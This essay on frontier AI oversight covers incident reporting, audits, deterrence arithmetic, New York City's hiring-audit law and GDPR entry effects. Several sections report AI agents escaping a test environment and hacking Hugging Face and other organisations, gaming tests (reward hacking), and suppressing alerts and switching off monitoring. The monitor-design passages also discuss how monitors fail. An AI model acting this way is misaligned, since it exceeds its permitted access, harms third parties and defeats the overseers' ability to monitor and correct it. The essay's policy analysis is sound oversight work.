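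This assumes that the rule works just as well later. If the delay cut e to 0.3, the expected net benefit of waiting would fall to 0.25, and the legislature would do better to act immediately. In this example, waiting for the reports is better only if e stays above 0.4.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI propose a strategy based on keeping choices open. They want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now and to spend very heavily on information, legal authority and expert staff.

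The strategy assumes that AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that a technology with serious military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Under the proposed policies, developers would report to government and disclose information to the public, and audits would check both. The policies would also protect whistleblowers, fund government testing and let agencies update definitions. Agencies and allied governments would have secure ways to share what they learn, and companies could exchange safety information without breaking antitrust law. Governments would set standards for protecting model weights and reform their hiring, perhaps with a reserve of private experts to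 call on in an emergency. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

Most of these measures would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. The public would pay much more than companies for these measures, and Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance that the money spent on any given one is wasted.

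One objection is that these rules suit the industry, since companies would escape binding limits for now. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the Biden-era rule but did not oppose the idea, and some developers have asked for audits. Winter and Bullock answer that companies have to put shareholders first and cannot be left to weigh risks to the public on their own. Bullock (2026) adds that a capable regulator is good for companies too, because a sudden public demand for regulation might otherwise produce clumsy rules. A reporting duty that the industry supports can still be useful, but that support is a reason to check whether the duty covers anything companies would rather keep to themselves.

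A more serious objection is that the government may miss its chance to act while it prepares. Winter and Bullock share this worry, which is why they want to start building capacity now. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. They reply to those who want strict limits immediately that such limits have no realistic chance of passing soon, and that their own measures improve on the status quo.

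But they do not name the condition that should trigger action, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because they worry that a government could abuse them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appears to them to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. This caution is understandable, but it means that a well-informed agency might see a danger coming and still have to wait for Congress, by which time e could be well below 0.4.

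### Published safety plans

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* says the framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company must review it every year, and publish and justify any major change within 30 days. A shorter report must accompany each new model, and large developers must summarise their risk assessments in it.

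A regulator can use these documents to see what a company has promised and compare it with what competitors promise, but learns much less about what the company does. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no specific standards for the disclosures, so a developer has to explain whether and how it manages a risk but doesn't have to manage it well. Europe's code of practice calls for more detail, including a report on how each model complies with the framework.

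The typical failure is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the required documents and review procedures without changing its conduct. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies, finds that practitioners often complain about rules that add work without a proportionate effect. It recommends tying each requirement to a specific decision in product development.

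However, even a vague plan can have legal force, because a company that breaks it may face legal action for deceptive practices, as with the White House Accord.

### Incident reports

A reporting duty covers only what the law defines as an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds for California: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute also includes a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

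Under California's SB 53, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Counsel Stack. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the state exempts the reports from public-records requests and gives the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year.

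Officials can learn from such reports how often safeguards fail outside the laboratory, which they cannot learn from tests before release. The California definition excludes much of this evidence, because most failures that could hurt somebody end up hurting no one. The law also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Those summaries could reveal a problem earlier, but only if the developer has noticed it.

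A reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for problems, since a developer that records nothing has little to report. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against putting safety concerns in emails, because an opposing lawyer may later read them to a jury. Casper and colleagues therefore want the law to require records as well as reports.

### Whistleblower protection

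Employees may know about a danger that their company has left out of its documents. A whistleblower law lets them report it to the authorities without losing their jobs, and it places almost no burden on an honest employer.

Whistleblowers give the regulator specific but haphazard evidence, since it depends on who comes forward. SB 53's special protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing that risk. An engineer on another team who notices that agents are leaving a test environment may not be covered. Winter and Bullock note that California's general law protects anyone who reports a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. They support a federal bill that would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, whether or not those dangers involve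 illegal conduct.

Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. This helps less than it might, because most frontier developers' staff work in the United States.

### Government testing

A government institute with access to a model can measure abilities that its developer has not looked for or does not want to publish. It may test the model with its safeguards switched off, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra, and it can compare models from different companies using the same method. Officials also gain experience they could not get from reading reports.

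Without a legal right of access, though, the institute sees only what the company chooses to show it, and only when the company chooses. Talent is another constraint. Winter and Bullock say the British institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but they still consider that far too little.

Tests before release also come too late to catch an escape during training, and a model may behave differently in ordinary use.

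### Providers that adapt to the test

A company that knows how the regulator will test its product can design the product to pass. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator that sees only a product's results can keep out every non-compliant provider without losing any compliant one. In their model, each provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator relies on non-compliant providers staying out because they expect to lose money, rather than banning them.

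Suppose the fee is 15 and a licence is worth 250 to a provider that passes. A non-compliant provider with a 6% chance of passing by luck expects to receive 15, so it gains nothing by entering. With a 10% chance, it expects 25 and will enter. To deter such providers, the test must pass bad products at most 6% of the time, and it must pass good ones more often than that.

Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this sort can work if, and essentially only if, every random blend of failing products also fails. (Formally, the set of failing result distributions must be closed and convex.) Suppose a rule requires a medical chatbot to answer more than 75% of questions correctly in English and more than 75% in Spanish. Model A scores 95% in English and 65% in Spanish, and model B the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that sends each question to A or B with equal probability scores 80% in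 both languages and passes without having improved either model.

The regulator could close this gap by rejecting every result that a blend of failing models could produce. If half the questions are in each language, it would have to require an average above 87.5%, because a failing model can score at most 75% in one language and 100% in the other. That rule would reject an honest provider whose model scores 85% in both languages. Testing only the average and setting the bar at 78% would accept that provider, but it would also accept model A, whose Spanish is poor.

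Checklists tend to have the same weakness. A product that misses any one item is non-compliant, so even if the regulator can enforce each item separately, it usually cannot enforce the whole list without admitting some bad products or excluding some good ones.

Whether a blend evades the rule depends on the rule's purpose. A patient who writes to the blended chatbot in Spanish gets a correct answer 80% of the time, which may be all the regulator wanted. But a good average isn't enough when the rule is meant to limit dangerous abilities. If a provider sends half of all requests to a model that would help build a weapon, an attacker who is refused can repeat the request until it reaches that model.

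In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used image classifiers that tell waterbirds from landbirds. A model trained not to rely on the background earned the maximum licence value of 250, while an ordinary model could not recover its fee of 15. Frontier AI is a harder case. If market access is worth 10,000 times the fee, the test must pass a bad product no more than once in 10,000 tries. The theorem also assumes that test results resemble ordinary use, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a model can undermine that assumption without any strategy on the company's part.

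### Who found the incidents of 2026

The summer's escapes were the first serious trial of these rules. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, the breach began around 11 July and Hugging Face detected it on 13 or 14 July. The company announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only through Hugging Face.

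A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference. OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, according to its technical report, and disclosed it publicly the next day, well within the 72 hours that New York will allow. But the company did not know for nine days what its agents had done, and a duty to report cannot fix that without a duty to monitor.

Other developers found their own breaches, but the public heard of them later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach may therefore have gone undisclosed for more than three months. Meta has also said that its AI systems got into places they should not have been, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking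 risks* (2026) reports.

California law may have required the developers to disclose the breaches. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the state's description of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The Hugging Face breach matches part of that description. But nobody died or was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the three categories of reportable incident that depend on harm do not apply. The category for deceptive models might apply, if escaping a test environment counts as deceiving the developer. The same reasoning seems to apply to Anthropic's breaches. New York's law was not yet in force, and whether European law required disclosure depends on how far the AI Act exempts research.

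Under British and EU data-protection law, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data has the same duty to notify whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. It is unclear whether the agent's developer must notify anyone about a breach at another company.

### What the California lawsuit brought out

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the number OpenAI had made public at 27. Bonta had served an investigative subpoena in October, so the power to demand answers may well have produced more evidence than publication and incident reports did.

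IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July.

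If the count is roughly right, a definition based on injury leaves out many cases. Suppose each loss of control has a 1% chance of hurting somebody. There is then a 45% chance that nobody is hurt in 80 cases, and a regulator told only about injuries would receive no reports. With reports of all 80 cases, it could study what they had in common without waiting for an injury.

Some earlier incidents might have served as warnings. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that the company ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had noticed a breach in mid-June, a duty to report near misses within 15 days would have required it to tell officials before 11 July, but the duty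 would have achieved nothing if the company missed the signs.

The company also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. In October, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it reported that agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If the agents actually did this and it raised the risk of catastrophe, it comes much closer to California's category for deceptive models than the July breach did.

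Bonta based the case on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are old and general areas of law. He argues that OpenAI's assurances about safe testing misled the public, so the company's published promises are now part of the evidence against it. The complaint also draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Competitors may conclude that it is safer to publish less. The best remedy is to require every frontier developer to report the same things, so that a company doesn't take on more legal risk by being more open than the rest.

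### What remains unproven about loss of control

The agents in these incidents escaped supervision for a time, but many researchers fear something more serious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) studies the danger of a system that seeks power and resists correction, so that its developer can no longer reliably predict or steer it. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach happened because its models went to extremes to do well in a test. They pursued a narrow goal by forbidden means, and there is no sign that they aimed to remain unsupervised.

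Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that such a system might need. Three authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered that property fully, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the state of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or following patterns set up by artificial prompts. The evidence leans against situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The two available studies on whether a model can copy itself and keep running independently reach opposite conclusions. None of the 19 assessments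 scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, so the evidence may be even weaker than it appears in their review. However, the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and therefore none of those involved in this year's escapes. Those incidents supply some of the realism that the experiments lacked, because agents broke out of a real test environment and attacked a real company. They make it much harder to dismiss reward hacking (earning a good score by means the developer did not intend) as something that happens only in the laboratory, but they provide little evidence about self-preservation or copying.

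Better experiments can close only part of this gap. A fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and spread would require researchers to let it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore think that researchers may be unable to obtain strong evidence on the most dangerous properties responsibly, and that regulators should not demand the same standard of proof for every kind of risk. In the meantime, they would prioritise tests that catch a model deceiving someone over tests that ask it about itself, since it may have memorised the right answers.

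## Enforcement and audits as AI use grows

A reporting duty or a published safety plan changes a company's conduct only if the company expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. That expected loss depends partly on how likely the regulator is to notice. As AI use grows, a regulator with a fixed staff examines a smaller share of it each year, so a rule that worked at first may stop working even though nobody has changed it.

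### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a firm complies if

q × F > G,

where q is the probability that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, F is the penalty, and G is the firm's gain from breaking the rule.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for each breach of its transparency and reporting duties, so the fine for a single breach lasting a year would be at most $365 million. If the company gained $200 million from the breach, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 200/365, or about 55%. If courts usually imposed half the maximum, the fine would be about $183 million, and the breach would be profitable even if detection were certain.

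The EU's cap of 3% of worldwide turnover depends on the company's size, not on how long the breach lasts. The table compares the two for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales that gains $200 million from one breach.

| Length of breach | Maximum fine, FRONTIER Act | Detection needed | Maximum fine, EU | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $30 million | No rate is enough | $600 million | 33% |
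| 1 year | $365 million | 55% | $600 million | 33% |
| 3 years | $1,095 million | 18% | $600 million | 33% |

The American fine is weakest against short breaches. This is a serious gap for frontier AI because a developer that skips a safety test may get most of the benefit in the weeks around a release. The European fine is weaker against smaller companies. For a company with sales of $5 billion, the cap is $150 million, less than the gain in the example.

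A fine fixed in dollars deters companies less as the industry grows. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in about $55 million a day. If breaking a rule raises its profits by 2% of sales, it gains about $1.1 million a day, which is more than a daily fine of $1 million. The fine for failing to register under the FRONTIER Act is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

Other sanctions can make up some of the difference. The bill would let the US Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue, which would raise q if the federal government were reluctant to act. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. For a developer with European sales of $4 billion a year, three months off the market would cost up to $1 billion, and a 20% chance of detection might then be enough.

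The condition applies only if the company knows it is breaking the rule. OpenAI did not know for nine days what its agents had done to Hugging Face. A fine cannot deter a breach the company has not noticed, but it can give the company a reason to monitor its systems, as long as the penalty for failing to monitor is heavier than the penalty for any breach it finds.

### What has to grow with the industry

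Suppose that 50 officials each examine 20 AI products a year, and that an examination finds an existing breach 60% of the time. With 10,000 products on the market, the officials examine a tenth of them, so q, the probability that a breach is found in a given year, is 6%. If the number of products triples every year while the staff stays the same, q falls to 0.7% after two years. To restore the original deterrent, the regulator would need nine times as many officials or a fine nine times as large. Raising fines is cheaper than hiring officials, but because of limited liability, raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence.

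There are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could visit all of them every year. But AI use is growing inside each company, where agents run more experiments and write more code than before. An annual visit that covered most of a developer's important decisions in 2023 would cover a much smaller share now.

Agencies need technically skilled staff to choose what to examine, and they compete for those staff with the companies they supervise. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. The threshold for a "very large" developer is $10 billion in spending over three years, about 33 times that budget.

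The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them. Fee income could grow with the industry, but it would not pay for reading audit reports or investigating incidents, so Congress would have to fund that work every year.

Testing takes computing power as well as people. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs are expensive when a model works on each task for hours, and the expense grows as models take on longer tasks. A regulator without its own chips has to ask the developer for them, which lets the developer influence how much testing the regulator does.

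A regulator's legal authority can be too narrow even when it has the experts and evidence it needs. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents make this division less clear and may delay intervention. If a recruitment agent built on a frontier model starts rejecting qualified applicants, the cause may lie in the model, which the AI Office supervises, or in the product, which a national authority supervises. Each regulator may then wait for the other to investigate.

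The AI Office's only known actions since August 2026 are requests for information, and no formal proceedings have been confirmed. Four months is a short time for a competition or product-safety case, so this does not show that the office is failing. But enforcement is slow compared with the Hugging Face attack, which was over in days. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that periodic oversight is poorly suited to supervising agents that act continuously.

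### New York City's audit law

New York City has the most closely studied audit mandate for AI. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test these tools every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

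For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search for employers' published audits and notices to applicants as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers in these figures did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether that description fits, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which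 an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The usual measure is an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 commonly prompts suspicion of discrimination under federal law. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

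This follows from the deterrence condition. A year of non-compliance could cost an employer at most $547,500 for one violation. If publishing a bad audit would add $1 million to the employer's expected losses from discrimination lawsuits, withholding it costs less even if the city is certain to find out.

New York City could easily miss violations of its AI hiring law. It had brought no enforcement action by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency in charge relied on complaints, but the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. The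 agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same documents.

If all 17 violations were real and included the agency's one finding, the agency recognised about 6% of them. At that rate, an employer deciding whether to comply faces an expected fine of at most about $32,000 a year. If the agency also hears of only a quarter of complaints, that maximum falls to about $8,000 for cases that depend on a complaint. The agency has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

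The published audits were also poor evidence. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central collection. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a problem. For example, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.8. If it also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio is 0.67.

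The law left much to the auditors' judgment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, how to interpret the evidence, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

The law did change some behaviour. Columbia News Service found employers who avoided hiring tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them for jobs elsewhere but not in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because no comparable law makes employers measure the bias of human recruiters.

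### What carries over to frontier developers

Regulating frontier AI differs from regulating hiring tools. There, a city agency with little technical expertise supervised many employers, most of whom rented their software and could not see how it worked. Frontier developers build their own models, and there are few enough for a regulator to identify them. Basing a law's coverage on computation, revenue or spending also leaves a company less room to decide for itself that the law does not apply.

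The FRONTIER Act would still leave developers some of that discretion. A developer would have to publish a new report whenever it made a "substantial modification" to a model, and report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Officials would write criteria for the first term, but the developer would apply both terms to facts that outsiders cannot see. If no report arrives, the regulator may be unable to tell whether nothing happened or the developer decided that the event did not count.

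AI developers also have a motive to stay silent. California used OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit, and a developer whose audit reveals a serious weakness may fear that the audit will be used in the same way. The FRONTIER Act handles this better than New York City did, because it requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each annual audit within 30 days and send a copy to the government. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after. A missing or altered audit would be easy to notice, but an official would still have to be able to recognise a misleading one.

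### Private auditors

Because developers pay for private auditing, oversight can grow without a matching increase in public staff. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already favour third-party audits. Illinois will require them from the start of 2027, and the White House Accord calls for auditors on a voluntary basis.

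The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were adequate. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time. Its work would cover the developer's internal use of models as well as public releases.

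A company with a weak plan can pass an audit of the first kind. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but these confirm only that certain management processes exist. Verifying that safeguards are adequate is more useful but much harder. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Nobody can measure that probability well, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one.

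The bill only partly removes the auditor's conflict of interest. It forbids the developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars pay that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses whom to hire next year. Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an honest, critical report halves its chance of keeping the contract, its expected loss is $50 million. If a lenient report carries a 10% chance of losing a licence worth $300 million, its expected loss is $30 million. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to be lenient, even though its pay for the audit doesn't depend on the result.

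Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the verification model, argues that competition will improve verifiers' methods because the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. The bill sensibly lets a verifier keep its licence when a client's safeguards turn out to be inadequate, if the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy and the developer had failed to act. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put warnings in writing. The threat of revocation is weaker for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier may work for decades before one exposes it. Competition may also reward the most accommodating verifier as long as developers choose their own.

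In Gujarat, a state in western India, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a remedy. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

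Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have been essential, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of exposure has little reason to work hard.

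A legislature could copy most of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose each company's verifier from the licensed ones. In the example above, a critical report would then cost the verifier nothing, and a 10% risk to its licence would be enough to keep it honest. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to write rules on conflicts of interest, which might allow some of these changes. But with only a few qualified verifiers, there would be little choice in random assignment, and developers would object to giving several outside firms access to their most valuable secrets.

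Auditors' work is harder to check for AI than for smoke emissions. A second team can repeat a test of a model's hacking ability or recount the incidents in a company's logs, but it cannot check by measurement whether the safeguards are adequate.

Verification is also limited by the government's power to act on the findings. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. Without such powers, a verifier could report the same serious fault twice in a row while the developer kept using the model.

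### Why human approval turns into a rubber stamp

Auditors and regulators rely on people inside the company who know what its systems are doing, and there are fewer of these people than job titles suggest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. It also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while human reviewers made fewer comments per line.

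An engineer who reviews 20 changes in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. One who reviews 400 has 72 seconds. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and the engineer catches 80% of flaws in 24 minutes but only 10% in 72 seconds. Over 1,000 working days, the number of serious flaws that get through rises from 4 to 360, although the company can still truthfully report that a human approved every change.

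Besides lacking time, reviewers have little incentive to read carefully, because when 999 changes in 1,000 are fine, approving everything is nearly always correct. They may also lose the skill they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well and became worse at reading and correcting code.

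*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. It recommends several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient, a developer might watch for a gradual decline in accuracy across thousands of patients, and a compliance officer might order retraining. The radiologist's work grows with every scan, while the other two jobs depend on aggregate data and grow much more slowly.

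### What can replace reading everything

Of the substitutes for reviewing every action, random sampling takes the least work. If 1% of an AI system's actions break a rule, a reviewer who carefully examines 300 random actions has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This holds whether the system took 10,000 actions or ten million, so the work need not grow with volume. But sampling shows how common a fault is and cannot stop a particular act. If one action in a million would cause a disaster, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including such an action.

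Automated monitoring covers every action and can stop some before they do harm, but it can also raise more false alarms than staff can properly check. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the monitor catches nine of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would then receive about 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 100 people, who would soon be approving flagged actions as automatically as they once approved code. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, which two people could check.

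A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks, especially if the company builds both from the same model. A more direct danger is that agents can suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, as OpenAI admitted in October that some of its internal agents could. Companies therefore need people who test the monitor by planting violations, and a way to stop the agents that does not depend on the monitor.

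A regulator can't learn from either method whether anyone at the company still understands its research. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check this. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. Together, they must thoroughly understand the design and how it behaves in practice, and know the results well. If they fail, they must stop that work, and any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

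No frontier developer is known to use such a test as a condition for continuing its research, so the evidence for it is indirect. An older experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully. The proposal must also satisfy the deterrence condition. If auditors examine 2% of contributions, and an engineer saves one working day by not studying the AI's code, the penalty for failing must exceed 50 working days to make studying worthwhile. A short pause is not enough, so the heavier penalty for repeated failures matters.

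A comprehension audit could catch a team that approved work it had never read, but it would be much less likely to catch sabotage that an AI system had hidden well enough to deceive a careful expert. The audit also does not require anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what industry researchers generally understand, which is rather little at present.

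## Compliance costs, barriers to entry and regulatory capture

Audits, reports and inspections cost money even when every company obeys the rules. Critics of tighter oversight therefore want legislatures to regulate AI only when they have a strong reason. In the test p × e × H > C, a law's costs (C) begin the day it takes effect, while its benefits depend on p, e and H, which nobody can measure well. Some losses are also hard to see, such as the start-up that never opens. A bad rule may also last, because the firms it protects will defend it.

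*Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out a procedure for applying this position. Officials should first show that a problem exists, and a few alarming cases would not be enough. They should then define the outcome they want, list the alternatives and rank them. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue that markets already produce too little research because inventors capture only part of the value they create, and that a strict rule can deepen the shortage. They would restrict developers in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable.

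### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $10 million. If the smaller company had a 10% profit margin before the law, it now loses $1 million a year. Any firm with that margin and sales below $20 million will close or never start.

The large company may gain more than it spends on compliance. If it takes over the customers of three such firms and earns the same margin on them, it gains $3 million and spends $2 million.

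The best-studied case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new entries fell by 47.2%.

The apps that were never launched probably matter more than those that were withdrawn. Developers withdrew apps that they already knew had few users, but they had to rely on forecasts when deciding whether to launch new ones. If those forecasts were perfect, higher costs would stop only the apps that hardly anyone wanted, whereas if they were worthless, halving the launches would also halve the later successes. The data were much closer to the second case, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000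 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) reply that Google was purging outdated apps at the time. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number of apps in its store showed no similar drop.

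This criticism is strong for app exits but weaker for new launches, because launches also halved on Apple's store. However, the law covered any app with European users, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and something else may have affected both stores. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided against launching one. The survey missed developers who had quit. Even so, the law probably reduced entry, though perhaps by less than the headline figure.

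*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave large firms an advantage. It tracks which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, especially Google and Facebook, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated.

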